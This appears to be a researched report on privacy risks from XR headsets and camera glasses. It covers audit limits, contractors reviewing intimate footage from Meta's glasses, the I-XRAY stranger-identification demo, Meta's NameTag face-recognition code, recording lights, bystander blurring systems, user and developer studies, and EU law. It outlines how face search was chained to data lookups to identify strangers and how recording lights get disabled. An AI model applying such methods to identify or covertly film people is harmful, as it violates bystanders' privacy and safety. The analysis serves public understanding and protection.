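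Supporters of access can reply that the platform cannot foresee every good use. A wearer with an unsteady gaze might need an app that smooths it in a way the headset's maker never thought of, and an app that describes the surroundings to a blind wearer needs the camera. Researchers need gaze paths and motion data to study how people use headsets and to find the kinds of attack described earlier. The restrictions also affect developers. *From Perception to Protection* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists blocking raw camera feeds among the protections that make apps less useful.

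Withholding gaze data can also favour the platform's own products. Apple's Persona avatar copies the wearer's gaze, but a rival that wants to offer a better avatar for video calls cannot get the data it needs to do this. Apple can defend the rule on privacy grounds, perhaps sincerely, but the rule still protects Apple from competition.

When data is withheld from developers, wearers must trust one company, which still has all the data, instead of many developers. The company can make mistakes, as when the Persona revealed what wearers were typing. It may also collect data itself. In the 2021 audit, only Facebook's own servers received the headset's serial number, which the owner cannot reset. Trimananda and colleagues could not decrypt all of the traffic to the platform, so they called their findings about it a lower bound.

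The main weakness of the closed approach is that restricting developers' access to the sensors also tends to make the system harder to audit. The Quest audits relied on unpacking and altering apps, while the Vision Pro audit needed motors and a mannequin. Even on the Quest, the more open platform, outsiders partly depended on the goodwill of Meta, which helped fund the AutoVR work and supplied an unlocked headset.

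Headsets should probably withhold gaze data and camera images from apps by default, because most apps use them only for selecting things or not at all. Apps that need more could ask for one type of data at a time, as in the research designs that pass on events or cropped images. Xiong and colleagues recommend separate permissions for spatial and biometric sensing, with an indicator that stays visible while an app uses them. These measures would not restrain the platform itself. Independent auditors would need a way to inspect what the operating system sends.

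### Where the auditors' view ends

An auditor who can read all the data leaving a headset still cannot see what happens to them afterwards. Suppose two companies run identical tennis games that send players' head and hand movements to a server, and both state in their policies that the data are needed for play. One company deletes the movements after each match, and the other uses them to recognise players who return under a new name. Both apps pass the audit because their traffic is the same.

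An audit of network traffic can disprove a company's promise not to collect certain data. Confirming a promise about how the company uses the data it does collect would require access to its servers and records.

The auditor can also miss analysis that happens on the headset. If an app used a small neural network to recognise the player locally and sent only a short identifier, that identifier would look like any other user ID in the traffic. Reading the app's code might reveal the neural network, but many developers obfuscate their code.

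Results also go out of date. Xiong and colleagues tested visionOS 2.1, and Apple has since reached version 27.2. They had to exclude 46 free apps that needed a newer version than their headset had. An update to a single analytics library can quickly change what hundreds of apps send, even if the apps' developers don't change their own code. Researchers can rerun the Vision Pro tester with little human work. Checking 50 apps by hand took about 48 hours, and at that rate the other 324 would have taken over 300 hours for every new version.

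## Case reports: camera glasses and the people around them

In February 2026, workers at Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing company that labelled images and videos to train Meta's AI, described footage they had reviewed from Meta's glasses. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, they told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, that it showed people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. An audit of network traffic could not have revealed this, because it cannot track images after they reach the company's server. Much of the evidence about camera glasses comes from cases like this one, in which a worker, a student, a programmer or a person on the street noticed something and made it public.

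### How a picture reaches a stranger's screen

The route depends on how the wearer uses the camera. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, described the routes for Meta's glasses.

| What the wearer does | Where the picture goes | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the camera button | The glasses, then Meta's app and the phone's camera roll | Apple or Google, if the phone backs up its pictures |
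| Uses an AI feature | Meta's servers | Reviewers at Meta and its contractors |
| Streams live | Straight to the audience | Anyone watching |

A setting called "Cloud media" also sends photos and videos to Meta for processing and temporary storage, unless the wearer turns it off. The AI features depend on Meta's servers, but they can answer the wearer's question without a person looking at the picture. People review images when Meta wants to improve its models. Sama's workers described and categorised the objects in each clip, and a model can learn from these labels to recognise the same objects elsewhere.

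Reports differ on whether wearers had a choice. Fortune (2026) attributed the footage to users who had opted in to sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder reported that users cannot turn the processing off. Both could be right if The Decoder meant the processing needed to answer a question. The EFF found a setting that stops the sharing of "additional data", but wearers cannot easily tell exactly which pictures that covers, and bystanders have no settings to change.

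Meta replied that it first filters the data to protect people's privacy, according to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds*. Part of this filtering seems to be automatic face blurring, which the EFF calls unreliable. Even perfect blurring would hide only people's identities, so workers would still see strangers undressing.

It is hard to doubt that contractors saw intimate footage, because several workers gave similar accounts and Meta defended human review as something its terms allow. It is less clear how much of the footage was intimate. Even if only one clip in 1,000 were intimate, a worker who labeled 500 clips a day would see one every other day on average, which is often enough to dread going to work. A thousand such workers would together see 500 intimate clips a day.

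Meta ended the contract within two months, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice. Cole (2026) reported in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* that more than 70 people have sued the company over the exposure of their intimate images. Some of them say they did not know the glasses had recorded them. No court has tested that claim yet, but one of the workers told the Swedish reporters that people would not have recorded such scenes knowingly. In October 2026, owners complained that their glasses had recorded conversations without permission after a software update. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*.

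### The senators' questions

At the end of October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They asked which images Meta uses for AI training, what safeguards it has against intimate filming without consent, and whether it had studied the glasses' potential for voyeurism before selling them. They gave Meta until November 25 to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Meta does not appear to have published a reply.

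The senators accepted human review of a picture when the person in it has knowingly asked for a service that needs it. They objected to showing workers strangers' intimate moments for training, because those strangers had not agreed to anything. They also pointed out that keeping the images for training gives people more time to leak or misuse them. This is a good argument for deleting a picture once the AI has answered, since the wearer loses nothing by it.

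They also asked whether people can have Meta delete data that its glasses have captured about them. This is harder for passers-by than for wearers. Wearers can find their own pictures through their accounts, but pictures of a passer-by are in strangers' accounts. To find them, Meta would have to search everyone's footage for the passer-by's face, which critics of the glasses don't want it to be able to do. Meta could search by time and place instead, but only for people who know when they were filmed. Not keeping the pictures would make most of these requests unnecessary.

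### Two students and a face search engine

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students showed that someone wearing Meta's glasses could look at a stranger and find out who they were. Henkel and Kremer (2024) described the students' video, in which Caine Ardayfio greets a woman at a subway station by name and suggests that they met through a local foundation. She agrees and gets up to shake hands, although the two have never met.

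Ardayfio and AnhPhu Nguyen called their system I-XRAY. The glasses sent video through an Instagram live stream, and the students' software passed the faces in it to PimEyes, a website that finds other pictures of the same face online. A large language model helped turn the results into a name and an occupation. The software then looked up further details, which could include an address, a phone number, relatives' names and part of a Social Security number, according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*.

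Anyone could already buy the glasses, stream to Instagram, search for a face and look up an address. The students connected these steps so that the wearer could look at a stranger and get the results without typing anything. This mattered because someone making the same searches by hand, with a phone photo and a laptop, would probably not have finished before the stranger left the platform. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* noted that large technology companies had declined to release such a product because of the danger.

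A demonstration video can be staged, but one of the strangers has given his own account. Kashif Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man claimed to recognise him and mentioned his work, WBUR (2025) reported. The doors closed before Hoda could ask how the man knew him, and he found out only when the video spread a month later. His account suggests that the demonstration worked on at least one person who had not agreed to take part. How often it failed or gave the wrong name is unknown, because the video shows only successes. A wrong match could be worse than no match if the wearer then went to somebody else's address.

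The students described the project as a "public awareness campaign". According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, they did not release the software, but they published instructions for leaving the databases it relied on. They chose the glasses because they look ordinary, but almost any camera would have worked, so the instructions rightly focus on the databases. Someone whose face no longer appears in the search engine is harder to identify through any camera, including a phone.

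### NameTag

Meta had been building its own face recognition. In February 2026, The New York Times reported from internal documents that the company was considering launching it that year. One memo suggested releasing the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to object would be busy elsewhere. On June 4, WIRED reported that much of the software was already inside Meta AI, the companion app for the glasses, which was on more than 50 million phones. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, The Next Web's summary of the findings, reports that Meta had added most of the components by January and called the feature NameTag.

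NameTag used three AI models. One found the faces in a picture, another cropped them, and a third converted each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same person. The app would compare this list with the faceprints in a database on the phone and show an alert if it found a match. The EFF counted 2,048 numbers in each faceprint. At four bytes per number, a faceprint takes up about 8 kilobytes, so 10,000 faces would take up about 82 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video. A phone would therefore have enough storage to keep a faceprint of everyone its owner walked past.

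Unlike I-XRAY, this design can name only people who are in its database, so the risk to privacy depends on who adds them. A list of 50 friends whom the wearer has added is a memory aid, whereas a list built from social media profiles would come close to the students' system. Meta did not tell WIRED whether it had already created the database. WIRED also found that the app would crop and store the faces it failed to recognise. This is the most troubling detail for bystanders, because those faces belong to people the wearer has no entry for.

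The evidence that the code existed is strong because others checked it. EFF staff confirmed it by static analysis (reading a program's code without running it). Another researcher connected a phone to a computer and added a face to the database by hand, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. The EFF called the code "active" on this basis, while Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) reported that the feature did not appear to be enabled. Both descriptions can be true because the software worked if someone switched it on with a developer's tools, but ordinary owners had no way to do so. None of this is evidence that NameTag identified a member of the public or sent faces to Meta.

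Meta's account changed over a few days. Before the report appeared, its spokesman Andy Stone told WIRED that "the feature does not exist", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". On June 5 the company released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. The following Monday, Stone called the feature "purely exploratory" and said that Meta had made no final decision. Stone's initial denial was accurate only in that no customer could use NameTag. Companies often ship unfinished features that they later abandon, so the code does not prove that Meta had decided to launch. Still, wearers could not have learned from Meta's public statements that the code was on their phones.

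The EFF welcomed the removal but expected Meta to try again, since the company had refused to rule that out. The EFF also asked for privacy laws that individuals can enforce in court. Meta could restore the feature in a later app update, and the glasses' cameras are as capable as before.

### Filming people who do not know

The harassment cases involve no face recognition and hardly any AI. In October 2025, 404 Media reported on Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that posted videos of men wearing Meta's glasses into massage parlours and asking the workers for sex. Cole also recounts a BBC report about a woman whose phone number appeared with a video of her. Strangers bombarded her with calls, and men who had seen the video stalked her at work. In August 2026, CBS News reported a similar complaint in *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*.

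These cases show that people use the glasses this way and that the videos can reach a large audience, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. EssilorLuxottica has said that it sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, so the 70 plaintiffs in the lawsuit over Meta's contractors amount to about one for every 100,000 pairs. That ratio is a poor measure of covert filming because the lawsuit concerns a different harm, people who never learn that somebody filmed them do not complain, and one owner can film hundreds of people. News reports are not a representative sample either, since reporters look for the worst cases. The true rate of covert filming could be far higher than the published cases suggest, though most owners may never do it.

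Meta has responded in several ways. In July 2026, the head of Instagram said the platform would ban users who post videos of themselves harassing or pranking people with the glasses. This reduces the reward for filming but doesn't affect videos that stay private or appear elsewhere. In September, Meta introduced glasses with no camera, so people who are content with audio can buy a pair that can't film anyone.

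Fortune (2026) found some bystanders using software and physical tricks to avoid being filmed, and others joking about singing Disney songs, presumably so that copyright filters would block the video.

### The recording light

A small light on the frame is the main protection both companies offer bystanders. The idea is over a decade old. Google (2013) told data protection authorities that the display on Glass, its earlier smart glasses, had to be on whenever the camera was recording, and that the company would not approve face-recognition apps for the time being.

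A recording light works only if the wearer doesn't cover or disable it. According to Gizmodo, Meta's glasses already blocked recording when the light was covered before Google's new pair appeared. Meta still announced an update for the same purpose in August 2026, so the original check must have had a gap. People have also physically disabled the light for years. A sensor that checks for darkness in front of the frame can detect tape, but it can't detect a light that has been disconnected and left uncovered. To catch that, the glasses need to confirm that the light is shining before they let the camera record.

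Google says its new glasses handle both. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) set out the company's protections in November, four weeks before the glasses go on sale. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) noted that Google says the glasses are "designed to" detect tampering and redact faces, and advised organisations to test these features before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. In July, eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026) had complained that Google would not explain what happens after tampering. Google now says the camera stops taking photos and videos.

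| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Covered light | Designed to block the camera | Blocks recording, since an update in August 2026 |
| Disabled light | Designed to block the camera | Owners have got around it |
| Faces in pictures for the AI | Designed to redact them before the model sees the picture | Tries to blur them in footage for labelling, with gaps |
| Use of those pictures for training | None | Possible, with human reviewers |
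| Face recognition | No plans, and a ban on apps that do it live | No final decision |

The comparison favours Google, but it sets promises about an unreleased product against the record of one that millions of people have used. Meta's glasses also turned out to be worse than they looked on paper.

The redaction applies when the wearer asks Gemini about the scene, but KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* points out that it does not apply to photos and videos the wearer saves. The man in the massage parlour would therefore get an unredacted video. His victim would have only the light, which comes on for saved pictures, and Google's terms of use, which forbid recording people without permission. If Google finds out that someone has broken the terms, it may disable their glasses.

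In Google's own research, bystanders said a sign of recording would help them most. But even people who notice and understand a recording light may be unable to act on it. An employee may not want to confront a boss, and a woman may not want to confront a man who has followed her. Juston Payne, a product director at Google, raised the same objection to a phone alert for nearby glasses, which the company is studying. He said such an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people wondering what to do next. Google is also considering switching the camera off in certain places, but a wearer might defeat that by putting the phone in airplane mode, and the glasses would have to track the wearer's location.

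Some venues in New York and London have banned camera glasses. Under a ban, staff deal with the wearer, whereas the recording light leaves that to bystanders. A ban also covers every brand and every use of the camera. However, staff have to spot glasses designed to look like ordinary ones, and people whose camera glasses have prescription lenses need to bring a second pair. Bans make most sense in places such as changing rooms and clinics, where one missed recording can do serious harm and few people have a good reason to film.

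### Markers, gestures and automatic blurring

Researchers have tried to build privacy protection for bystanders into the camera itself. *EVALUATAR* (Bukhari, Ji et al., 2026) surveys 15 such systems. Most of them find the faces or bodies in each camera image, decide which to protect, and blur or mask those before anyone sees the picture. The systems differ mainly in how they decide which people to protect.

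Some systems rely on bystanders to express a preference by wearing a visible marker, making a hand gesture at the camera or registering in advance. This gives bystanders control, but they have to know about the camera and do something every time, or else join a register that may need a picture of their face. The system must also match each gesture to the right person in a crowd and remember it as people move.

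Other systems decide from context whom to obscure. BystandAR, which Bukhari and colleagues consider the most advanced system for headsets, uses the wearer's gaze, sound and a map of the surroundings to identify the person the wearer is interacting with, and obscures everyone else. This suits a tourist filming a friend in a busy square. It would presumably not protect the massage parlour worker, since the man in the glasses is looking at her and talking to her. BystandAR also needs an eye tracker, which most camera glasses lack. A simpler rule, obscuring every face unless the person agrees to be shown, would protect her, but it would also spoil many holiday videos.

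These systems are awkward to test because researchers usually ask volunteers to walk past someone in a headset, and each walk is different. BystandAR's original evaluation had 16 participants and measured speed only on Microsoft's HoloLens 2. A slower headset might process fewer images a second and leave a moving face uncovered for longer.

EvaluatAR replaces the live volunteers with recordings. The experimenter puts on a headset in front of a screen showing a video of bystanders, and the framework records the sensor data, including gaze, and the headset's position relative to a marker. It can then replay the same video and data on another headset, or through a changed version of the software, and log what the software hides and how fast it runs. The marker matters because moving the head 10 centimetres sideways while looking at something 2 metres away changes the angle to it by nearly 3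 degrees, which could move the recorded gaze from one face to the next.

Bukhari and colleagues ran the framework on the HoloLens 2, the Magic Leap 2 and the Quest 3, with both BystandAR and a system that responds to hand gestures. They also replayed cases in which BystandAR had failed to protect someone, changed the software, and confirmed that the new version did better on the same input. With live volunteers, they could not have known whether the software had improved or the volunteer had walked differently.

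Recordings cannot show whether people remember the gesture, feel comfortable making it or trust the result. Bukhari and colleagues leave those questions to later studies with live participants. A high average score can also hide a serious weakness. If a system covers a face in 99% of images, a one-minute video at 30 images a second still shows the face in 18 images, and a face search engine may need only one. For video, the better measure is the share of people whose faces never appear.

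All of these systems also depend on the wearer's device to apply the protection. They can protect bystanders from careless wearers and from the company's servers, but not from a wearer who has deliberately disabled the recording light with a drill, because that person would also switch off the blurring.

### The case for the glasses

Most uses of camera glasses harm nobody. The EFF, which advises readers to think twice before buying a pair, mentions tattoo artists filming their work with the client's consent and people filming extreme sports or family birthdays. Having both hands free helps with all of these.

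Defenders of the glasses often reply to critics that phones already record in public. The EFF answers that glasses are harder to notice than a raised phone, can record for hours, and may pick up a passcode in a café or a bank balance at a cash machine without the wearer intending it. The defenders' argument is stronger for face search, because I-XRAY would have worked with a phone and banning glasses would leave face search as dangerous as it is now. But it does not address covert filming, which is easier with a camera that looks like ordinary glasses. Hidden cameras have long been on sale too, but few people wear one by habit or have an innocent explanation ready if it is found.

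Blind people have the most to gain from camera glasses. An assistant with a camera can read a letter or find a door for them, even if it sometimes makes mistakes or is misled by text it reads. Face recognition could also tell them who has just walked into the room. Senator Markey, a critic of Meta, recognizes this benefit. In a March 2026 letter about the company's plans, his office acknowledged that the technology "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users" (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

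Strict protection for bystanders can make the glasses less helpful to blind wearers. If the glasses redact every face before the AI processes the image, a blind wearer cannot ask whether the person opposite is smiling. More limited face recognition could restore some of that help. The glasses would recognise only people who had agreed to be on the wearer's list, compare faces on the phone, and delete all other faces immediately. NameTag, as WIRED described it, also compared faces on the phone but kept unrecognised faces. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked whether it was building the feature for blind people.

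## Surveys and interviews with wearers, bystanders and developers

In a Chinese survey, 65% to 90% of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something if someone nearby recorded them with camera glasses. Most said they would avoid the camera, and very few said they would complain to the authorities. Case reports cannot provide such figures, but survey answers may not match behavior, because it is much easier to say one would confront a stranger than to do it.

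### Bystanders in streets, gyms and hospitals

For the survey in *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) described six scenes to 293 people in the role of bystander and 232 in the role of wearer. The scenes were a travel video in the street, shopping in a mall, a work meeting, a hospital visit, a party with friends and a workout in a gym. On a scale from 1 to 7, bystanders' concern averaged 5.07 and wearers' 4.59. Concern was highest in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26). Wearers also rated how reasonable recording was, and their average was above the neutral 4 in every scene, from 5.92 in the street to 4.17 in the gym.

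Wearers and bystanders who knew each other did not always have more similar levels of concern. The largest difference, 0.79 points, was at the party, so wearers may take their friends' agreement for granted. In the work meeting, 35% of bystanders would simply accept the recording, compared with 10% to 15% in the other scenes, but this is weak evidence of approval because people may not want to object in front of colleagues.

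The survey cannot separate the effects of place, relationship and purpose, because the people in the gym were strangers filming a workout and the people at the party were friends filming for fun. To test the effect of purpose alone, researchers would have to keep the gym and the strangers and change only the reason for filming.

Bystanders wanted more control than wearers would give them, especially over sharing and being asked first. In the gym scene, the two groups differed by 1.04 points on information about sharing and by 0.81 points on prior consent. Only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought a recording light was enough, and the two groups disagreed with each other about what to add.

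| Extra notice | Bystanders in favour | Wearers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A clearer visual signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| A message to nearby phones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer saying so | 34.5% | 59.7% |

Wang and colleagues then asked ten researchers and designers and ten owners of camera glasses to rate 12 protections. Both groups thought that switching the camera off automatically in sensitive places would protect people best (6.8 and 6.0 out of 7). The owners rated an app that asks each bystander for permission 5.8 for protection but only 2.6 for convenience. One owner imagined having to ask 100 people at a tourist site, which would take 25 minutes at 15 seconds each. For public places, 80% chose a ring of lights around the camera, and no owner chose hand gestures. Wang and colleagues therefore propose different protections for different places, though they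 have not built such a system. The ratings come from designers and wearers, so they are a poor guide to what people who only get filmed would prefer.

How the glasses record may also matter. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research on such glasses, reports that speech-triggered recording did better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear.

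It is unclear whether people will get used to the glasses. In the Chinese survey, wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, but bystanders' concern stayed high at every level of familiarity. However, only 4.4% of the bystanders, or about 13 people, had used such glasses. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had used them, and most were enthusiasts imagining a purchase. Over 80% of all respondents had a degree. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it does not show how anyone's attitude changes. Before answering, everyone saw photographs of the recording light and an explanation of it, which real bystanders do not get.

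### What wearers think headsets collect

Most survey participants answer questions about headsets in the abstract. Radway, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *More Modalities, More Problems*, had 23 people use five Quest 2 apps for three to five minutes each, without telling them that the study was about privacy. The researchers then asked participants what each app had collected.

Most participants knew that the apps collected new kinds of data, such as head, body or hand movements, but some had little idea how. When asked how the headset tracks hands, one participant guessed echolocation instead of cameras, and another thought it worked through the eyeballs.

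Almost everyone mentioned tracking they had actively used, but only a few mentioned tracking that continues in the background. Most listed hand data for a game of punching and chopping. Fewer than half as many listed it for a game about walking a plank above a city, even though that game also displayed their hands. Some thought the plank game measured their heart rate, presumably because it was frightening. People seem to infer what an app collects from what they do in it. This is a poor way to judge the risk of being identified, because a game can identify players from movements unrelated to winning.

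All the participants were under 30, and only four had spent more than half an hour in virtual reality. All four saw a privacy difference between tracking a hand and tracking a mouse, compared with slightly over half of the others. Experience may help people understand the risks, but people who buy headsets early may also already know more about technology.

People seem least prepared for inferences about their emotions. *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (2024), a survey of 464 XR users, found that they knew little about sensors' ability to capture involuntary bodily signs of emotion, and that this limited how they tried to protect themselves. The 20 active users interviewed in *What are they gonna do with my data?* (S.B., Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did expect headsets to collect physiological data, but were left unsure by vague privacy policies. The two findings are compatible, because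 someone can expect a headset to record bodily signals without realising that software might infer their mood from them.

### Whether concern changes behaviour

More than 100,000 Beat Saber players have made recordings of their movements public on BeatLeader. These players may still care about privacy. Ibragimov and Ragan note that players have to submit a recording to get a score on the leaderboard. Many players probably also don't know that the recordings can identify them.

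One of Radway and colleagues' participants described the same problem with hand tracking. He felt he should refuse it, but thought he would then be unable to use the product at all. In *PrivaCI in VR*, Kablo, Kleber and Arias Cabarcos (2025) surveyed 1,198 people in Germany and found that many were dissatisfied with their privacy controls. Consent and the recipient of the data were key to whether people accepted data sharing, regardless of their age, education or experience with virtual reality. People may therefore fail to act on their concern as much because they lack good options as because they lack interest.

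### An AI assistant that explains privacy policies

People might act on their concern more often if they got clear information while choosing an app. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 people in a simulated app store on a Quest 3. Participants looked at three productivity apps at a time and chose one or none, first with the ordinary store page and then with two versions of a GPT-4o-based assistant, in varying order. Both versions rated ten aspects of each app's privacy policy red, yellow or green and answered questions, one in a text chat and the other through a talking avatar.

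Participants asked the assistant nine follow-up questions on average. Many said they had previously ignored privacy policies, and several said the assistant helped them understand the risks. But the researchers did not test participants' understanding. Someone who has just heard a confident explanation may feel well informed and still be wrong about what the app collects.

The assistant affected some choices. Participants still chose mainly by price, usefulness and appearance, but several ruled out apps with poor privacy ratings. The study could not measure how many would have chosen differently without the assistant, because each round used different apps and the ordinary store always came first. By the second round, participants also had practice and could probably guess the study was about privacy.

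Neither the avatar nor the chat was clearly better. Some people found the avatar natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare" at them. The chat let people reread answers, though some found the amount of text overwhelming. A spoken summary with a transcript might combine the advantages of both. However, an assistant that reads only the policy cannot warn people about data flows the policy omits, and the audits found many of these.

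### What developers know about the threats

Cai and colleagues contacted 412 XR developers between June 2024 and June 2025 and interviewed 23 of them for about 90 minutes each. All 23 had published at least one app, 15 had at least two years' experience, and two had worked on apps with over a million downloads. Because only about 6% of the developers contacted took part, the sample may well overrepresent those who care about security.

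Before seeing any examples, the developers named an average of 2.1 kinds of sensitive XR data that their own apps collected. After seeing a list of nine kinds, they named 4.8. They did worse at recalling attacks, which the researchers had sorted into seven categories. Without help, the developers recalled fewer than one category on average, and six recalled none.

The developers recognised harassment in social apps most readily, and eight called social attacks the most important. Many also took seriously the secret recording of other people and the guessing of passwords from movement. Thirteen said developers often rely on outside code without checking it, which fits the audits' finding that such code sends much of the undisclosed data.

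The developers were more likely to dismiss attacks that alter what the wearer perceives or make the wearer feel ill. Some thought these attacks too difficult, and eight saw little motive for them. One said, "you can't earn money from it right?" Cai and colleagues call this a misconception. It is a reasonable guess about how common such attacks will be, but it doesn't justify ignoring an attack that could injure someone, for example in a medical app.

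Ten developers believed that an app that runs only on the headset needs no extra protection. Such an app exposes less data, but it can still store data insecurely. After the demonstration, nine developers still considered some data, such as movement or controller vibration, not very sensitive.

Developers often held someone else responsible. Five said that users could deal with attacks that cause sickness by taking off the headset or closing their eyes. That works only if the wearer notices the attack in time, and a wearer may walk into a wall before noticing that an attacker has shifted the boundary. Three considered leaks through the hardware the responsibility of headset makers and governments. Others accepted responsibility themselves, and one said that the team that builds the app is ultimately responsible.

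| Support the developers asked for | Developers who raised it, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Better ways to warn and educate users | 14 |
| Tools to moderate content and behaviour | 13 |
| More openness about what outside code does | 13 |
| Tools to check or alter input and output, for example by blurring | 9 |

These counts include only people who brought up a subject in conversation, so they probably understate how many would agree if asked. Seventeen also complained that existing guidance was impractical or out of date, and several said that small companies cannot afford security experts. Four of the 14 who had published through Meta said their apps had received no detailed security and privacy review.

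Cai and colleagues argue that developers overlook tools that already exist. Fourteen developers did not know of program-analysis tools that find vulnerabilities, and 14 did not know of protections built into an operating system or game engine. Developers could start using the analysis tools immediately, but the researchers' example of a built-in protection was Arya, a research prototype that developers cannot switch on in a commercial headset. Checklists and warnings inside the programs that developers already use would help them find the analysis tools, but only headset makers can make protections like Arya available.

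### Consent to sensing that does not stop

A permission prompt suits a single act, such as taking a photo, because the user knows when it happens and roughly what the picture will contain. In a headset, one tap can authorize hours of tracking. When the prompt appears, nobody can judge what the data will reveal, because that depends on what the wearer does later. New wearers also have to decide when they know least about the device. Radway and colleagues point out that these early answers may stay in force after the wearers' understanding and preferences have changed.

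Every participant in the study understood from the prompt that the app was requesting microphone access, but many thought it could listen only when they pressed a microphone button. In fact, it could listen at any time while the app was in use. Repeating the prompt every few minutes would correct this misunderstanding, but it would constantly interrupt people, and they would probably soon accept without reading.

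The Quest 2 has one switch in its system settings that controls hand and body tracking for all apps. Nearly all participants understood that the switch applied everywhere, mostly because they had found it in the headset's settings rather than in an app. This is good evidence that the design of a control affects what people understand, because the researchers could check the answers against how the headset works. However, users cannot allow tracking for one game and refuse it for another, and about half of the participants worried that the single switch gave away too much.

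In *Designing Privacy Interfaces for Informed Consent in Virtual Reality*, Paneva, Winterhalter and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of a better consent interface, the Sticker Book, which they built for a game with six rooms. Players put a green or red sticker beside each kind of data, which is listed with a short note on its purpose. An icon stays visible while data is being collected, and players can change their choices at any time. If a room needs data that a player has refused, they can either skip the room or change the setting.

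Ten of the 18 players refused at least one permission at the start, most often for location or voice. Two of the ten later skipped a room rather than share their location, and the other eight changed their settings when the game asked. Those eight may have agreed because they now understood what the data was for, or because they wanted to see the next room. The game collected no data, and players spent an average of only 1.6 minutes with the book during a single session.

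The study did not compare the Sticker Book with an ordinary prompt, so it shows that people will use detailed controls but not that the controls improve their decisions. Paneva and colleagues cite some support from a phone experiment, in which people who saw pictures of the data their apps had collected became more concerned and often stopped using the apps sooner. A fair test in virtual reality would give similar players either stickers or ordinary prompts, collect real data, and ask both groups a month later what they had agreed to.

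## What laws and standards require

Most laws that apply to headsets and glasses, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), attach their strictest duties to listed kinds of data and to particular purposes. Under the GDPR, for example, the same stream of head and hand positions can be ordinary data when used to play a game but specially protected data when used to log in. Much of the data that XR devices collect does not fit clearly into any listed category.

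### When movement or gaze counts as biometric data in the EU

The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, which includes motion telemetry stored with a player's account. It also covers recordings without names if someone is reasonably likely to work out whose they are. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that this can depend on who holds the data. Nair and colleagues have matched players by their movements, so a company with labelled recordings of the same players could hardly call a nameless copy anonymous.

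Biometric data is a narrower category. Under Article 4, it must result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and it must allow or confirm their unique identification. Raw head positions probably don't meet this definition until software turns them into something like a movement profile. Article 9 forbids the use of sensitive data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, but it covers biometric data only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely. This part of Article 9 therefore applies to a headset that checks a user's movements or gaze at login, but not to a game that forwards the same data to draw an avatar.

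Health data is sensitive regardless of why it is processed. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian declaration of interests, the court also held that data can be sensitive because of what others can infer from it. For example, a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. If a company searches gaze recordings for signs of dementia, those recordings would therefore be health data, even if the company never tries to recognise anyone. It is unsettled whether recordings also count as health data when a company could run such a search but doesn't. If they do, nearly all motion telemetry would be sensitive.

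Two proposed changes to the GDPR, neither yet law, would affect biometric logins and AI training. The European Data Protection Board, which is made up of national regulators, welcomes the first in its notice *115th Plenary meeting*. It is a new exception for biometric logins that stay under the person's sole control, and an iris login whose template never leaves the headset would presumably qualify. The second would give people less control over their data. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that member states back proposals that would explicitly let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, and would remove the unconditional right to object.

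The rules for camera glasses depend largely on who is responsible for processing the data. The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes, and many wearers will claim this exemption. But in 2014 the Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Manufacturers cannot use the exemption for their own processing, and Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, interprets the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) as saying that makers cannot pass their duties on to customers. In the statement, the EDPB calls face or voice recognition on glasses a high risk in public spaces. However, it describes the statement as preliminary, and the statement creates no new duties.

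### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines biometric data without the GDPR's condition about unique identification. One of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) says to interpret the term in the light of the GDPR, so a lawyer could argue that the condition still applies. This would matter mainly for gaze data that a developer had coarsened until nobody was recognisable, because a full gaze path can identify people anyway.

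The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Read literally, this includes a headset that predicts which button the wearer is about to choose. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than the definition because it mentions only emotions. The maximum fine for violating it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

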